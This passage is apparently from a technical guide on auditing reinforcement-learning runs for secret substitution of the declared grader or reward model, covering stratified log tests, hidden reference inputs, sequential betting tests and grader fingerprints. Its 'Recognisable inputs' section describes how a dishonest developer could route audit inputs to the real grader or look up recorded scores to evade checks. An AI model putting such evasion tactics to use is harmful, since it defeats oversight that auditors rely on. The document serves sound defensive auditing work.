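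The honest drift of 0.02 SD applies to the whole log. A single topic may drift further, because movements in different topics partly cancel, so the auditor needs to know each topic's usual drift. In this example, a topic drift of 0.1 SD would still leave 0.3 SD unexplained.

Li's live-monitoring experiments show how much pooling topics can hide. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers across six topics, scored on five criteria. A quarter of the way through, helpfulness fell slightly in the creative topic. A cheap judge scored every answer, and a strong judge scored a random sample. Li compared a monitor that pooled the topics with one that tested every combination of topic and criterion.

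| Share scored by the strong judge | Runs missed, topics pooled | Runs missed, topics separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 27% |

The pooled monitor never detected the change. With a more severe fall and a 30 percent sample, it missed the fall in 58 percent of runs, while the separate tests missed it in 5 percent, even though the alarm threshold allowed for all 30 combinations. In this experiment the answers got worse and the judge stayed the same, but pooling would dilute a local change of judge in the same way. When Li placed the fall in other combinations, the separate tests detected it in anywhere from none to all of the runs at the 30 percent sample.

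The log can be divided by language, source of prompts or range of response lengths as well as by topic. Statisticians call each subset a stratum. The definition of a stratum must not use the score. Prompt features are safer to use than response features because training changes the responses, but a rule such as "send short responses to the cheap model" is easiest to detect when the log is divided by length.

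### The price of searching

If an auditor tests 1,000 honest strata at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent each, about 50 will trigger false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the overall rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.005 percent, so a one-sided test requires a shift of 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.645. The correction remains valid when strata overlap, but it is then stricter than necessary.

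The table divides the running example's log into equal strata and assumes that the substitute scored episodes in only one stratum and scored them 0.5 SD too high. The test allows for 0.02 SD of honest drift. The last column gives the number of substituted episodes needed for 80 percent power, assuming that scores are independent and the auditor knows the baseline exactly.

| Strata | Episodes in each | Standard errors required | Substituted episodes needed |
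|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.6 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 1,230 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.4 | more than the stratum holds |

Correcting for a search over 1,000 strata instead of one raises the required number of standard errors by a factor of only 2.4, whereas the smaller strata make each standard error 32 times as large. The finer division still helps as long as the substituted episodes stay together. If they are spread over ten of the 1,000 strata, each of those ten needs about 340 substituted episodes.

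Searching by time within each topic multiplies the number of tests again. With 50 periods for each of 1,000 topics, the threshold is 4.75 standard errors, and the average cell has only 20 episodes. Thresholds this high also depend on the far tail of the distribution, which a bell curve may approximate poorly for small strata. Shuffling labels avoids assuming a bell curve, but 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001, and reaching 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 shuffles.

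Searching by time or type of task does not help detect substitutions that are random and spread evenly over both. In the running example, each of the 1,000 strata would contain about 20 substituted episodes, which would raise its mean by 0.01 SD. The test can detect only a rise of more than 0.12 SD, even before any allowance for drift. Time windows have the same problem, because any division of the data leaves the shift the same size and increases the noise.

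### One half to search, one half to confirm

The Bonferroni correction works only if the auditor fixed the list of strata before looking at the scores. Among 1,000 honest strata, the highest typically lies about 3.2 standard errors above its expected mean. An auditor who noticed that stratum and tested it alone would get a p-value of around 0.0007. Adjusting its boundaries to include a few more high scores would make the result look stronger. The auditor can't correct for the number of tests afterwards, because nobody knows how many other strata the auditor might have chosen to test.

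The remedy is to split the log at random before looking at it. The auditor can explore one half freely, redrawing topics or following up odd clusters, then write down a precise definition of the suspicious stratum and test it once on the other half. All responses to one prompt must go into the same half, because their scores are correlated and a chance pattern in one half would otherwise reappear in the other. The log should also be split by prompt rather than by date, since splitting by date could put an entire block in one half.

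In the example with 5,000 episodes in a topic, each half has about 2,500, with a standard error of 0.02 SD, so the shift of 0.4 SD is 20 standard errors in each half. Splitting the log loses some power when the shift is weaker. If a stratum's shift is 4.2 standard errors in the full log, a corrected test over 1,000 fixed strata finds it 64 percent of the time. In each half, the same shift is only 3 standard errors. An auditor who takes the ten highest strata from the search half and tests them in the other half, correcting for ten tests, finds it about 50 percent of the time. When a sensible list of strata exists beforehand, testing the whole log against that list is better.

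Confirming a result on the second half of the scores rules out chance, but not innocent causes such as a new batch size or an easier set of prompts, which affect both halves equally. The auditor can also use the second half only once, because changing the definition after a failed test and trying again makes that half part of the search.

### After an alarm

The prompt mix is the quickest thing to check. The auditor compares the shares of task types inside and outside the flagged stretch, then recomputes the stretch's mean score using the outside shares. The auditor next checks the dates of software releases, including changes to the chat template, batch size and maximum response length. Outage records and the status field can show a declared fallback. The developer may also have announced a change of grader. DeepSeek's second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used preference-based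 rewards only in the last 400, so an auditor would expect a jump in scores when those rewards began.

If the developer rents the judge, a change in scores may originate with the provider, which may not explain it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten providers. Of the providers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Independent records like these could still help an auditor date a provider's change.

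An explanation should account for the size and duration of the shift as well as its date. A 40-minute outage doesn't explain six hours of high scores. When the developer documents a legitimate change, the auditor may need a new baseline for later scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about live monitoring, where a detected break can invalidate the earlier calibration.

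The auditor should then look for the same pattern in other runs and at other times. If the same topic scores high in every trusted run, the declared grader probably favours it. If scores rise whenever the system is busy, an undeclared fallback is more likely, and the auditor can test this by checking whether scores rise again in the next busy period. A single outage may never recur, so failing to find a repeat is weak evidence against a substitution.

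The auditor should report the size of any shift in scores that remains unexplained. Suppose a stretch of 20,000 episodes scores 0.5 SD higher than the episodes on either side. Adjusting for the prompt mix removes 0.1 SD, and allowing for drift removes another 0.02 SD. That leaves 0.38 SD, with a standard error of about 0.015 SD for groups of eight. The auditor can report that figure, when the stretch began and ended, and which causes have been checked, and ask the developer which grader was running then.

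## Inserting inputs whose scores are already known

An auditor who gets involved before training starts can record the declared grader's scores for a secret set of prompts and responses, called reference inputs, and then send the same inputs to the live grader during the run. If the declared grader is still in use, the new scores should match the recorded ones. With this check, the auditor doesn't have to rely on asking the developer afterwards which grader was running.

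Unlike replay, this method doesn't rescore logged episodes, so it works even if nobody can run the declared grader once training has begun. Logged scores can drift legitimately as the model improves and the mix of prompts shifts, which limits tests on the log. This method avoids most of that drift because the reference inputs stay the same throughout training. Their scores can change only if the grader changes, or the software or hardware running it does.

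### What to arrange before training

Someone independent has to confirm that the recorded scores come from the declared grader, for example by hashing its weights. Otherwise the developer could record the substitute's scores at the start, and every later comparison would match. The auditor should also record scores at several batch sizes and under other settings an honest developer might use. Depositing a hash of the inputs and their scores with a third party prevents anyone from changing the record unnoticed.

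The reference inputs must enter where ordinary responses leave the training software, so that they pass through the same queue, load balancer and fallback rules. A request sent straight to the declared grader's server would skip the step where a substitution might occur. The training software should label the reference inputs only after grading, because an earlier label would let the routing software treat them differently. It should then drop their scores before updating the model.

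### How many insertions are enough

Suppose a substitute scores a random fraction f of all requests, and let p be the probability that its score for a reference input is visibly wrong. Each insertion then exposes the substitute with probability f × p. The probability that at least one of m independent insertions does so is:

1 − (1 − f · p)^m

The table gives the number of insertions needed for a 95 percent chance of detection.

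| Substituted fraction f | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

At Li's price for a strong judge and short inputs, 2,995 insertions cost less than $5. The formula is similar to the one for tells, the scores that a declared grader almost never gives, but p is usually much larger here. A score of 0.62 may be ordinary in the log but clearly wrong for an input that the declared grader scored 0.35.

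The mismatches also give an estimate of f, which the mean of the log alone can't provide. If 3,000 insertions produce 60 mismatches and p is 1, then f is about 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. The sizes of the mismatches show how far the two graders differ.

### Spacing the insertions

The formula assumes that the insertions reach the substitute independently of one another. Routing software can break this assumption, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such case. From 5 August 2025, a bug sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server.

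If requests for scores were misrouted at those rates, an auditor with p = 1 would need 373 independent insertions at 0.8 percent and 18 at 16 percent. Insertions that share a session improve detection much less. If the auditor sends 149 insertions in 15 sessions and each session stays with one grader, the chance of catching a 2 percent substitution is 26 percent, compared with 95 percent if the insertions were independent. Anthropic also reports that its usual evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Comparing individual scores avoids this problem because a later correct score doesn't cancel an earlier wrong one.

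To detect a block of substituted episodes, the auditor needs to spread the insertions throughout the run, because sending them all on the first day would miss any block that started later. If the auditor places one at a random point in every 3,000 episodes, the log in the running example needs 334 insertions, and any block of 20,000 episodes contains at least five. With p = 0.5, the chance that all five miss the substitute is about 3 percent.

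### Noise and tolerance

A reward model run under identical settings should reproduce its scores exactly, so p is close to 1. If batch size or other settings change the scores slightly, the auditor has to ignore differences below some tolerance. Some of the substitute's scores will also fall within that tolerance, which lowers p.

For example, suppose the declared grader's score for a given input varies with an SD of 0.1 (the noise), in the running example's units, and the auditor has averaged enough recordings to know each input's typical score. The substitute scores 0.5 SD higher on average, but the difference varies between inputs with an SD of 0.5. If the noise and the differences are normally distributed, the tolerance must be about 0.37 SD to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole set at 5 percent. The share of the substitute's scores that fall outside the tolerance, p, is then about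 65 percent, and the auditor needs about 230 insertions at f = 2 percent. If the noise has an SD of 0.3 instead, the tolerance grows to 1.24 SD, p falls to about 10 percent, and the auditor needs about 1,450 insertions.

AI judges give coarser scores, so a substitute often matches the declared judge by coincidence. Li had pairs of judges grade about 1,500 texts in each of two collections. When the judges were two versions of Gemini, their grades differed on 16 to 37 percent of texts, depending on the criterion. When they were the same model but one had stricter instructions, their grades differed on 23 to 74 percent. If p is similar to the figures for the two Gemini versions, an auditor would need about 400 to 960 insertions to detect a 2 percent substitution from one criterion. Comparing all the criteria at once would raise p, because a different grade on any one of them is enough to detect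 a substitute. These figures may overstate p somewhat, because each judge graded each text only once, so some of the differences may come from randomness within a judge.

That randomness also causes false alarms. If the declared judge departs from its recorded grade 1 percent of the time, 149 insertions produce at least one mismatch in 78 percent of audits even when no substitution has occurred. The auditor could restrict the set to inputs on which the judge gave the same grade in many repeated recordings. But these are likely to be easy cases that a substitute would grade the same way, so the restriction also lowers p.

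### Inputs close to a tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, took the opposite approach and looked for inputs on which a model is nearly tied between two answers. A language model gives every possible next token a value, and at low temperature it almost always picks the token with the highest value. A small change to the weights doesn't alter the output when one token is clearly ahead, but even a tiny change can decide between two tied tokens. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test falls to zero when one token leads, but grows without limit for almost any small change when two or more tie.

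They found such inputs by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tried. The method performed about as well as the best methods that use a model's output probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only its text.

For an AI judge, the equivalent would be a response on the border between two grades. The auditor would have to record how often the judge gives each grade, because there is no single correct score. A new batch size or processor can also change which grade the judge gives, and the auditor has to accept those changes as legitimate. Border inputs are therefore better for detecting a change than for proving that a different grader caused it.

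Inputs may not need such careful selection when the reward model outputs a number. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a model's log probabilities, which are continuous, like a reward model's scores. One token of input and one of output were enough to detect changes as small as a single step of further training, despite noise between runs. If the log keeps raw scores at full precision, even a model closely related to the declared reward model may rarely match a recorded score within a narrow tolerance.

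### Testing while the run continues

An auditor who inserts inputs during a run will probably want to look at the results as they arrive. Li tried a test that allows this while keeping false alarms under control, which the usual rolling test doesn't. The reference inputs, which Li calls anchors, were 200 texts with human ratings. At every fifth position in a stream of 1,200 answers, the current judge re-scored one anchor drawn at random. Li measured the gap between judge and human as:

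g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so g does too. Li calculated the original judge's average gap, q, over all the anchors before the stream began. The quality of new answers can't affect the gap, because the anchors and their ratings never change. In a training run, the same comparison would show whether scores changed because the grader was replaced or because the model improved, which is hard to tell from the logged scores.

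Li's test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor updates it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · (q − g))

The stake λ depends only on earlier results and is small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the judge is unchanged, g averages q and the wealth doesn't tend to grow. A harsher judge tends to push g below q, which tends to make the wealth grow. A second bet with the sign reversed tests for a more lenient judge. With q = 0.5, a stake of 1 and g exactly 0.45 on every anchor, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.05, so it reaches 100 after 95 anchors.

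Jean Ville proved that the wealth in a fair game of this kind has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. Because this limit covers the entire game, the auditor can check the wealth after every bet and stop at any time. Li ran ten games, one for each direction on each of the five criteria, with an alarm if the wealth in any of them reached 100. This kept the overall false-alarm rate to at most 10 percent.

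Li tried two real changes of judge, each starting a quarter of the way through the stream. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash. The other kept the model but told it to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt.

| Change | Texts | Runs with the correct result | Median positions until the anchors' alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Assistant answers | 60 of 60 | 498 |
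| New version | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 555 |
| Strict instructions | Assistant answers | 110 of 120 | 370 |
| Strict instructions | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 205 |

For the new version, a correct result means that the anchors detected the change. The strict instructions set a harder test, because they lowered the scores of new answers and could trigger a separate monitor for falling quality. Li attributed the alarm to the judge if the anchors raised theirs first or no more than 300 positions after the quality monitor. The answers had also got worse in half of these runs, and attributing the alarm to the judge counted as correct there too. In the ten failures, the anchors' alarm came too late. (The paper's abstract puts the perfect result for summaries at 240 of 240, but its table covers 120 runs.)

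Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With only 50 anchors and one insertion every 20 positions, Li detected the new version in 7 percent of runs on each collection.

The betting test raised false alarms on 2 of 60 unchanged streams of assistant answers, about 3 percent, while the rolling test raised them on 75 percent. On summaries, the rolling test's rate was 67 percent. When the judge did change, the rolling test raised the alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on assistant answers. Li also tried a method related to the cumulative sum, with thresholds set from 60 other unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8 percent but detected the new version of Gemini in only 8 percent of runs.

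In all of these experiments, the new judge scored everything after the change. A substitute that scores a random 2 percent of requests shifts the average gap by only a fiftieth as much. Detecting a shift 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many anchors, so a version change that took about 100 anchors to detect would take roughly 250,000. An auditor looking for a substitute that scores a small random share of requests should therefore compare each new score with the declared judge's recorded score for the same input and count the mismatches.

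The auditor can also bet that mismatches will occur more often than the declared judge's honest rate. If that rate is 1 percent, the substitute scores 2 percent of requests, and 37 percent of the substitute's grades differ from the record, then with a well-chosen stake the auditor's wealth would reach 20 after about 1,400 insertions on average. Using 20 as the threshold limits the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. If the declared judge were perfectly consistent, the auditor could flag the first mismatch and would need only about 400 insertions for a 95 percent chance of detection.

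### Monitoring whole models with fixed prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole models. Its system sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts every few hours, using 800 short requests per round, and turns the answers into embeddings. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the new answers' embeddings and those from the first round. It then adds up these distances, gets a p-value by shuffling labels, and combines the p-values from successive rounds with a method related to Li's bets.

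For validation, they ran models on their own server and made one change at a time while the monitor sampled the models every hour. The changes included switching from Qwen to Llama, from one Qwen version to the next, from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, and from one piece of serving software to another. The monitor raised an alarm in the next round after each of these changes. It needed 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

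These were also complete changes, but *You've Changed* (2025) gives some evidence on partial ones. It reports that, with fixed prompts and a KS test, large samples of text could consistently reveal a difference in how much each of two models contributed to a mixture.

The alarm for new serving software would be a problem in an audit, because the model's weights hadn't changed. Leshin and colleagues saw a similar alarm in December 2025 while monitoring commercial providers. The provider, Parasail, confirmed that a physical failure had forced it to move to another supplier's hardware. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every round in November triggered an alarm for Kimi K2, while the endpoint run by the model's developer stayed stable. An auditor with recordings from only one hardware set-up could mistake changes like these for a substitute.

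### Repeated inputs already in the log

If nobody prepared a reference set, the log may still contain some free checks. A deterministic grader gives the same score whenever it receives exactly the same prompt and response. If a substitute scored a random fraction f of episodes, the chance that the two graders each scored one member of an identical pair is:

2 · f · (1 − f)

For f = 2 percent, this is 3.9 percent. If the two graders' scores always differ visibly, 100 independent pairs have a 98 percent chance of including at least one with different scores. If they differ visibly only half the time, the chance is about 86 percent.

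Long responses rarely repeat word for word, but short ones such as multiple-choice answers, single numbers and stock refusals can recur within a group or when a prompt is reused. The auditor can find these repeats by comparing hashes of the grader's full input, but should first ask whether the software stores scores for reuse. If it copies the first score whenever an input recurs, the scores will always match, whichever grader produced the first one.

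Pairs of identical responses scored far apart in time can reveal a substituted block, because one may fall inside the block and the other outside. Two identical responses in the same group usually can't, since the software scores them at nearly the same moment. Pairs also don't help if an episode's content determines which grader scores it, because identical content always goes to the same grader. If a substitute scored the whole log, no pairs would differ.

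When two copies of the same input get different scores, the difference doesn't show which score came from the declared grader, and an honest change of batch size or instructions can also cause it. AI judges may often produce such differences even without a substitution. If the declared judge gives different scores to 20 percent of identical pairs, replacing it for a random 2 percent of scores raises that rate to at most about 23 percent. Detecting the increase with 80 percent power requires about 1,000 pairs and an accurate figure for the rate without substitution.

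### Recognisable inputs

Even a crude reference set can reveal outages, cost-saving rules and changes by a provider, because these occur whether or not anyone is checking. But a developer who wants to hide a substitute can send the reference inputs to the declared grader and everything else to the substitute, so the inserted scores all match, however many there are. Cai and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that does much the same with questions that look like a test. Zhu and colleagues allow the choice of model to depend on the prompt and on earlier requests, so they want an auditor's prompts to be indistinguishable from ordinary traffic.

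Invented test questions may differ from training prompts in length, style or formatting, so the auditor should take reference inputs from real traffic, such as episodes from an earlier run with the same set-up. Each reference input should also match the stage of training at which it will be used, because old episodes can look out of place once the model writes longer responses, and they don't test how the grader scores the longer ones.

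Platforms that pay people for small online tasks have long been hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, list the usual design rules. The questions should have unambiguous answers, resemble the others in meaning and structure, and appear to the same worker as rarely as possible, because repetition makes them recognisable. Following these rules requires a large set of questions, which is expensive when experts have to supply every answer. For an AI grader, the reference scores come from the declared grader, so the auditor can use thousands of inputs, each only once.

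Keeping these inputs secret from the developer is harder. If the developer's own computers produce the recorded scores, the developer can keep a copy of every input and return the recorded score whenever one reappears. Adding thousands of decoys that the auditor never inserts doesn't help, because a program can look up all of them. The scores have to be recorded on a machine that the developer can't monitor, which means lending the declared grader to a third party for a short time. A developer that refuses to release the weights for replay may refuse this too, although the third party could delete its copy before training starts.

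The reference set also has to include inputs from the affected topic, because otherwise no number of insertions will find the substitute. In the earlier example, the substitute scores 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes in one topic, or 0.1 percent of a million-episode log. If p is 1 and the auditor samples inputs in proportion to traffic, a 95 percent chance of detection takes 2,995 insertions. It takes only 14 if they all come from the affected topic, where the substitute scores a fifth of the episodes. An auditor who doesn't know which topic to suspect could insert 14 in each of 1,000 topics for about $22 at Li's price.

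Even a secret set drawn from real traffic and used only once can fail if the developer controls the software that sends inputs to the grader. That software can identify the auditor's texts without reading them, because no model in training has just produced them. An independent party would have to inspect or operate the software to rule this out.

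## Recognising a grader by its scoring habits

An auditor who arrives too late to insert reference inputs, or who can't hide them from the developer's software, can still use the ordinary scores. One grader may score long answers higher, and another may rarely give the top grade. A stable pattern that distinguishes a grader from others is its fingerprint. To use one, the auditor needs to know how the declared grader usually scores, but not what it would have given a particular response.

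Changing an AI judge can change the scores even when everything else stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat this as a basic problem of measurement in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* and study it on four datasets. But a judge can be recognised from its scores only if they differ systematically from other judges' scores, because random disagreements, however frequent, don't show which judge gave the scores.

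### Habits visible in an ordinary log

| Habit | What the log must hold | Still visible in GRPO advantages? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values and rounding | Raw scores at full precision | No |
| Ties between responses to one prompt | Scores and group identifiers | Yes |
| Spread of scores within a group | Raw scores and group identifiers | No |
| Dependence on length or style | Scores and lengths or responses | Within groups, but rescaled |
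| Gaps between languages or topics | Raw scores and task types | Mostly not |
| Treatment of each rubric item | Sub-scores | No |

The simplest habit to check is which scores a grader can give. A judge that averages seven equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can give only multiples of 1/7, so it can't have produced a score of 0.4. Many reward models are also limited in the scores they can give, because they compute in a 16-bit format in which the gaps between possible values widen further from zero. The scores that Christian and colleagues list for a small Gemma-based model fit this pattern, with gaps of 1/64 just below 4, 1/32 just above 4 and 1/16 around −9. If that were the declared grader and a substitute computed in 32 bits, nearly all the substitute's scores would fall in these gaps. In the running example, the log would contain almost 20,000 scores that the declared grader couldn't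 have given. However, an engineer can change the number format without changing the model, and rounding every score before logging removes the evidence.

The number of tied scores and their spread also depend on the grader's design. A judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5 produces many ties within a group, while a reward model produces few. The three judges with typical within-group SDs of 0.0005, 0.032 and 0.102 would be easy to tell apart if each scored complete groups. If the substitute scored only one response in eight, the group's spread would mostly reflect the declared grader.

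How a grader scores length is a useful habit to examine because even a sparse log usually records length. Suppose the declared grader adds 0.1 SD for every 100 words and the substitute subtracts 0.1 SD. If the substitute scored a random 2 percent of the episodes, the slope for the whole log would fall from 0.1 to 0.096. If response lengths have an SD of 200 words, a million independent scores would determine the slope to within about 0.0005, so chance couldn't explain the fall. But a change in the responses could easily alter the slope by 4 percent. If the substitute instead scored every episode in one block, the slope within that block would reverse, and about 200 episodes would be enough to show it.

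Differences in scores between languages can also help identify a grader. Graders can give the same answer different scores in different languages, and some are more generous in languages with little training data. An auditor can compare the gap between, say, English and Swahili scores in two stretches of the log, provided the quality of the model's Swahili hasn't changed between them.

### How judges treat the items of a rubric

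Some AI judges give an overall mark as well as a score for each criterion. The auditor can then estimate how much weight the judge gives each criterion by fitting:

overall = w₀ + w₁ · s₁ + … + w_k · s_k + residual

Here s₁ to s_k are the sub-scores and the w's are the weights. The size of the residual is also informative, because judges differ in how closely their overall marks follow their own sub-scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which AI judges compare chat models. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the sub-scores left more than 90 percent of the variance in the overall verdicts unexplained. Scores on supposedly separate criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so an auditor may be unable to estimate their individual weights reliably. A judge's implied weighting can serve as a fingerprint only if it is stable, which Bhat and Varma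 test in *What makes the whole?*

If the software combines the sub-scores by a fixed formula, the weights describe the software rather than the judge. The auditor can instead look at how often each item passes and which items tend to pass together. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that AI judges' ratings were skewed and that a judge's rating of one attribute influenced its ratings of others. An honest change to the order of the criteria could therefore alter these pass patterns.

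A judge may be easier to identify from its verdicts on minor criteria than on major ones. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports from three systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. Agreement was lowest on criteria labelled "nice to have", at 74.2 percent, compared with about 81 percent on the others.

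*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that when two judges picked opposite winners, they still agreed on verbosity 92.5 percent of the time, but on internal consistency only 59.6 percent of the time. It seems that judges often agree on which answer is longer but differ in how much they value length, whereas they may not agree on which answer is consistent. An auditor can measure length without a judge, so differences in how judges value it are easier to find in a log.

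### Habits that need chosen inputs

Scores in an ordinary log reflect both the grader's scoring habits and the quality of the responses. If long answers score higher, the grader may reward length, or the long answers may be better. To separate these explanations, the auditor needs probe inputs that change one feature and keep the rest fixed.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias. For each of a set of school maths questions, it used a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of that answer of about 480, and a wrong answer of about 180. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. All five models showed a significant difference. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score a short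 wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

The reward models responded more uniformly to hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent, and all five preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A habit that every grader shares can distinguish them only by its strength. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise text that resembles particular language models' style. One model writes all the responses in a training log, so this bias would look like a general offset that moves as the model's style changes.

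AI judges may not depend much on length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every judge they tested with one rubric for comparing pairs. Two judges in commercial use had a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the order of the two responses influenced the verdict, although both were highly consistent when repeating the same comparison. Swapping the order is a simple way to test for this bias, but an ordinary log can show it only if the judge compares responses and the software varied and recorded their order.

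The auditor can probe the suspected substitutes at any time, but has the declared grader's answers to the same probes only if someone recorded them before it became unavailable. For a finished log, probing mainly helps the auditor choose which features to compare. If a suspect penalises padding and published tests show that the declared grader rewards it, the auditor can look for that difference in the slope of score on response length.

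### How well a classifier can identify a judge

The most direct evidence that a grader can be recognised by its scores comes from *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), in which nine AI judges each scored the same 120 video-based items three times, giving 3,240 evaluations. The judges were consistent with themselves but hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's α was only 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier given only the rubric scores identified the right judge for 77.1 percent of the evaluations, compared with 11.1 percent by guessing. Adding measures of each judge's disposition raised this to 89.9 percent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which come from the same developer, could be distinguished with 99.6 percent accuracy.

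These figures come from a single-author preprint and one kind of task, so they may not carry over to a training log. The classifier also had several rubric scores for each evaluation, whereas many logs hold only a total. Nasser's measures of disposition include how the judge cites evidence and how much its scores vary on repetition, and a log with one number per episode contains neither. An auditor who repeats the experiment should put all scores for the same item in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the classifier could learn how each judge scored that item instead of how the judge scores in general.

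Other tasks give mixed support. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had language models evaluate assessments of merchant risk and found biases from −0.33 to +0.77 points, depending on the evaluator. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every language-model judge missed the human scores in the same direction on grade descriptions whose meaning depended on the human raters' conventions. A shared reluctance to give top grades may explain this, but the data couldn't distinguish it from other possible causes. An auditor who found such harshness in a log would learn little about which judge produced the scores.

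The wording of the rubric can also affect how easy judges are to tell apart. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among AI judges without bringing them closer to humans. The two judges in *Autorubric* had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53, far above the 0.042 that Nasser's nine judges had on a related scale. A developer who writes precise criteria to improve training may therefore also make the judges harder to identify from their scores.

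### Reward models trained alike

Reward models trained in the same way can still score the same response differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared ten reward models with identical training data and settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for the same response had a median variance between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the type of prompt, or an SD of about 2.

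Most of that disagreement disappeared when they compared the difference between a better and a worse response to the same prompt.

| Type of prompt | Mean variance of the better response's score | Mean variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning prompts, the ten models therefore differed almost entirely in an offset common to both responses. An auditor with raw scores might recognise that offset, but it would almost disappear from the advantages. The experiment probably understates how much separately trained models differ, because the ten shared nearly all of their computation. They were small output layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on the same frozen language model.

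A reward model's scoring habits depend more on the language model it was built from than on the last stage of training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), an early study with models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. On test data like their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant answers. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often.

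Some of these inherited differences have a recognisable direction. When Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored "Freedom" highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher, a difference of about 0.4 SD. The language models the reward models were built from showed the same split.

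The researchers then trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings to rule out differences in training. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of it appeared to take roughly 100,000 or more pairs, and even then a Qwen-based model differed from both. This suggests that a substitute built on a different language model may keep recognisable scoring habits even if its developer trained it on the same preferences. The models in this test scored short answers to questions about values. A log of maths problems may contain nothing comparable, so the habits might not show up there.

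### From flagged episodes to the substituted fraction

To estimate from scoring habits which grader was used, the auditor fits a classifier to scores from the declared grader and from plausible substitutes. These substitutes might include the declared grader's previous version, a cheaper model from the same provider or the fallback named in the software's configuration. The classifier's inputs are whatever the log records for each episode, such as the score, sub-scores, length, language and position within the group.

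If the declared grader's scores come from an old run and the suspects' scores come from new responses, the classifier may learn to distinguish the old responses from the new ones rather than one grader from another. The suspects should therefore score the same responses that the declared grader scored in the trusted stretch.

On held-out test data, the auditor measures the true-positive rate, which is the share of the substitute's episodes that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of the declared grader's episodes that it flags by mistake. The formula for tells then gives the substituted fraction, with flags in the place of tells:

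f = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

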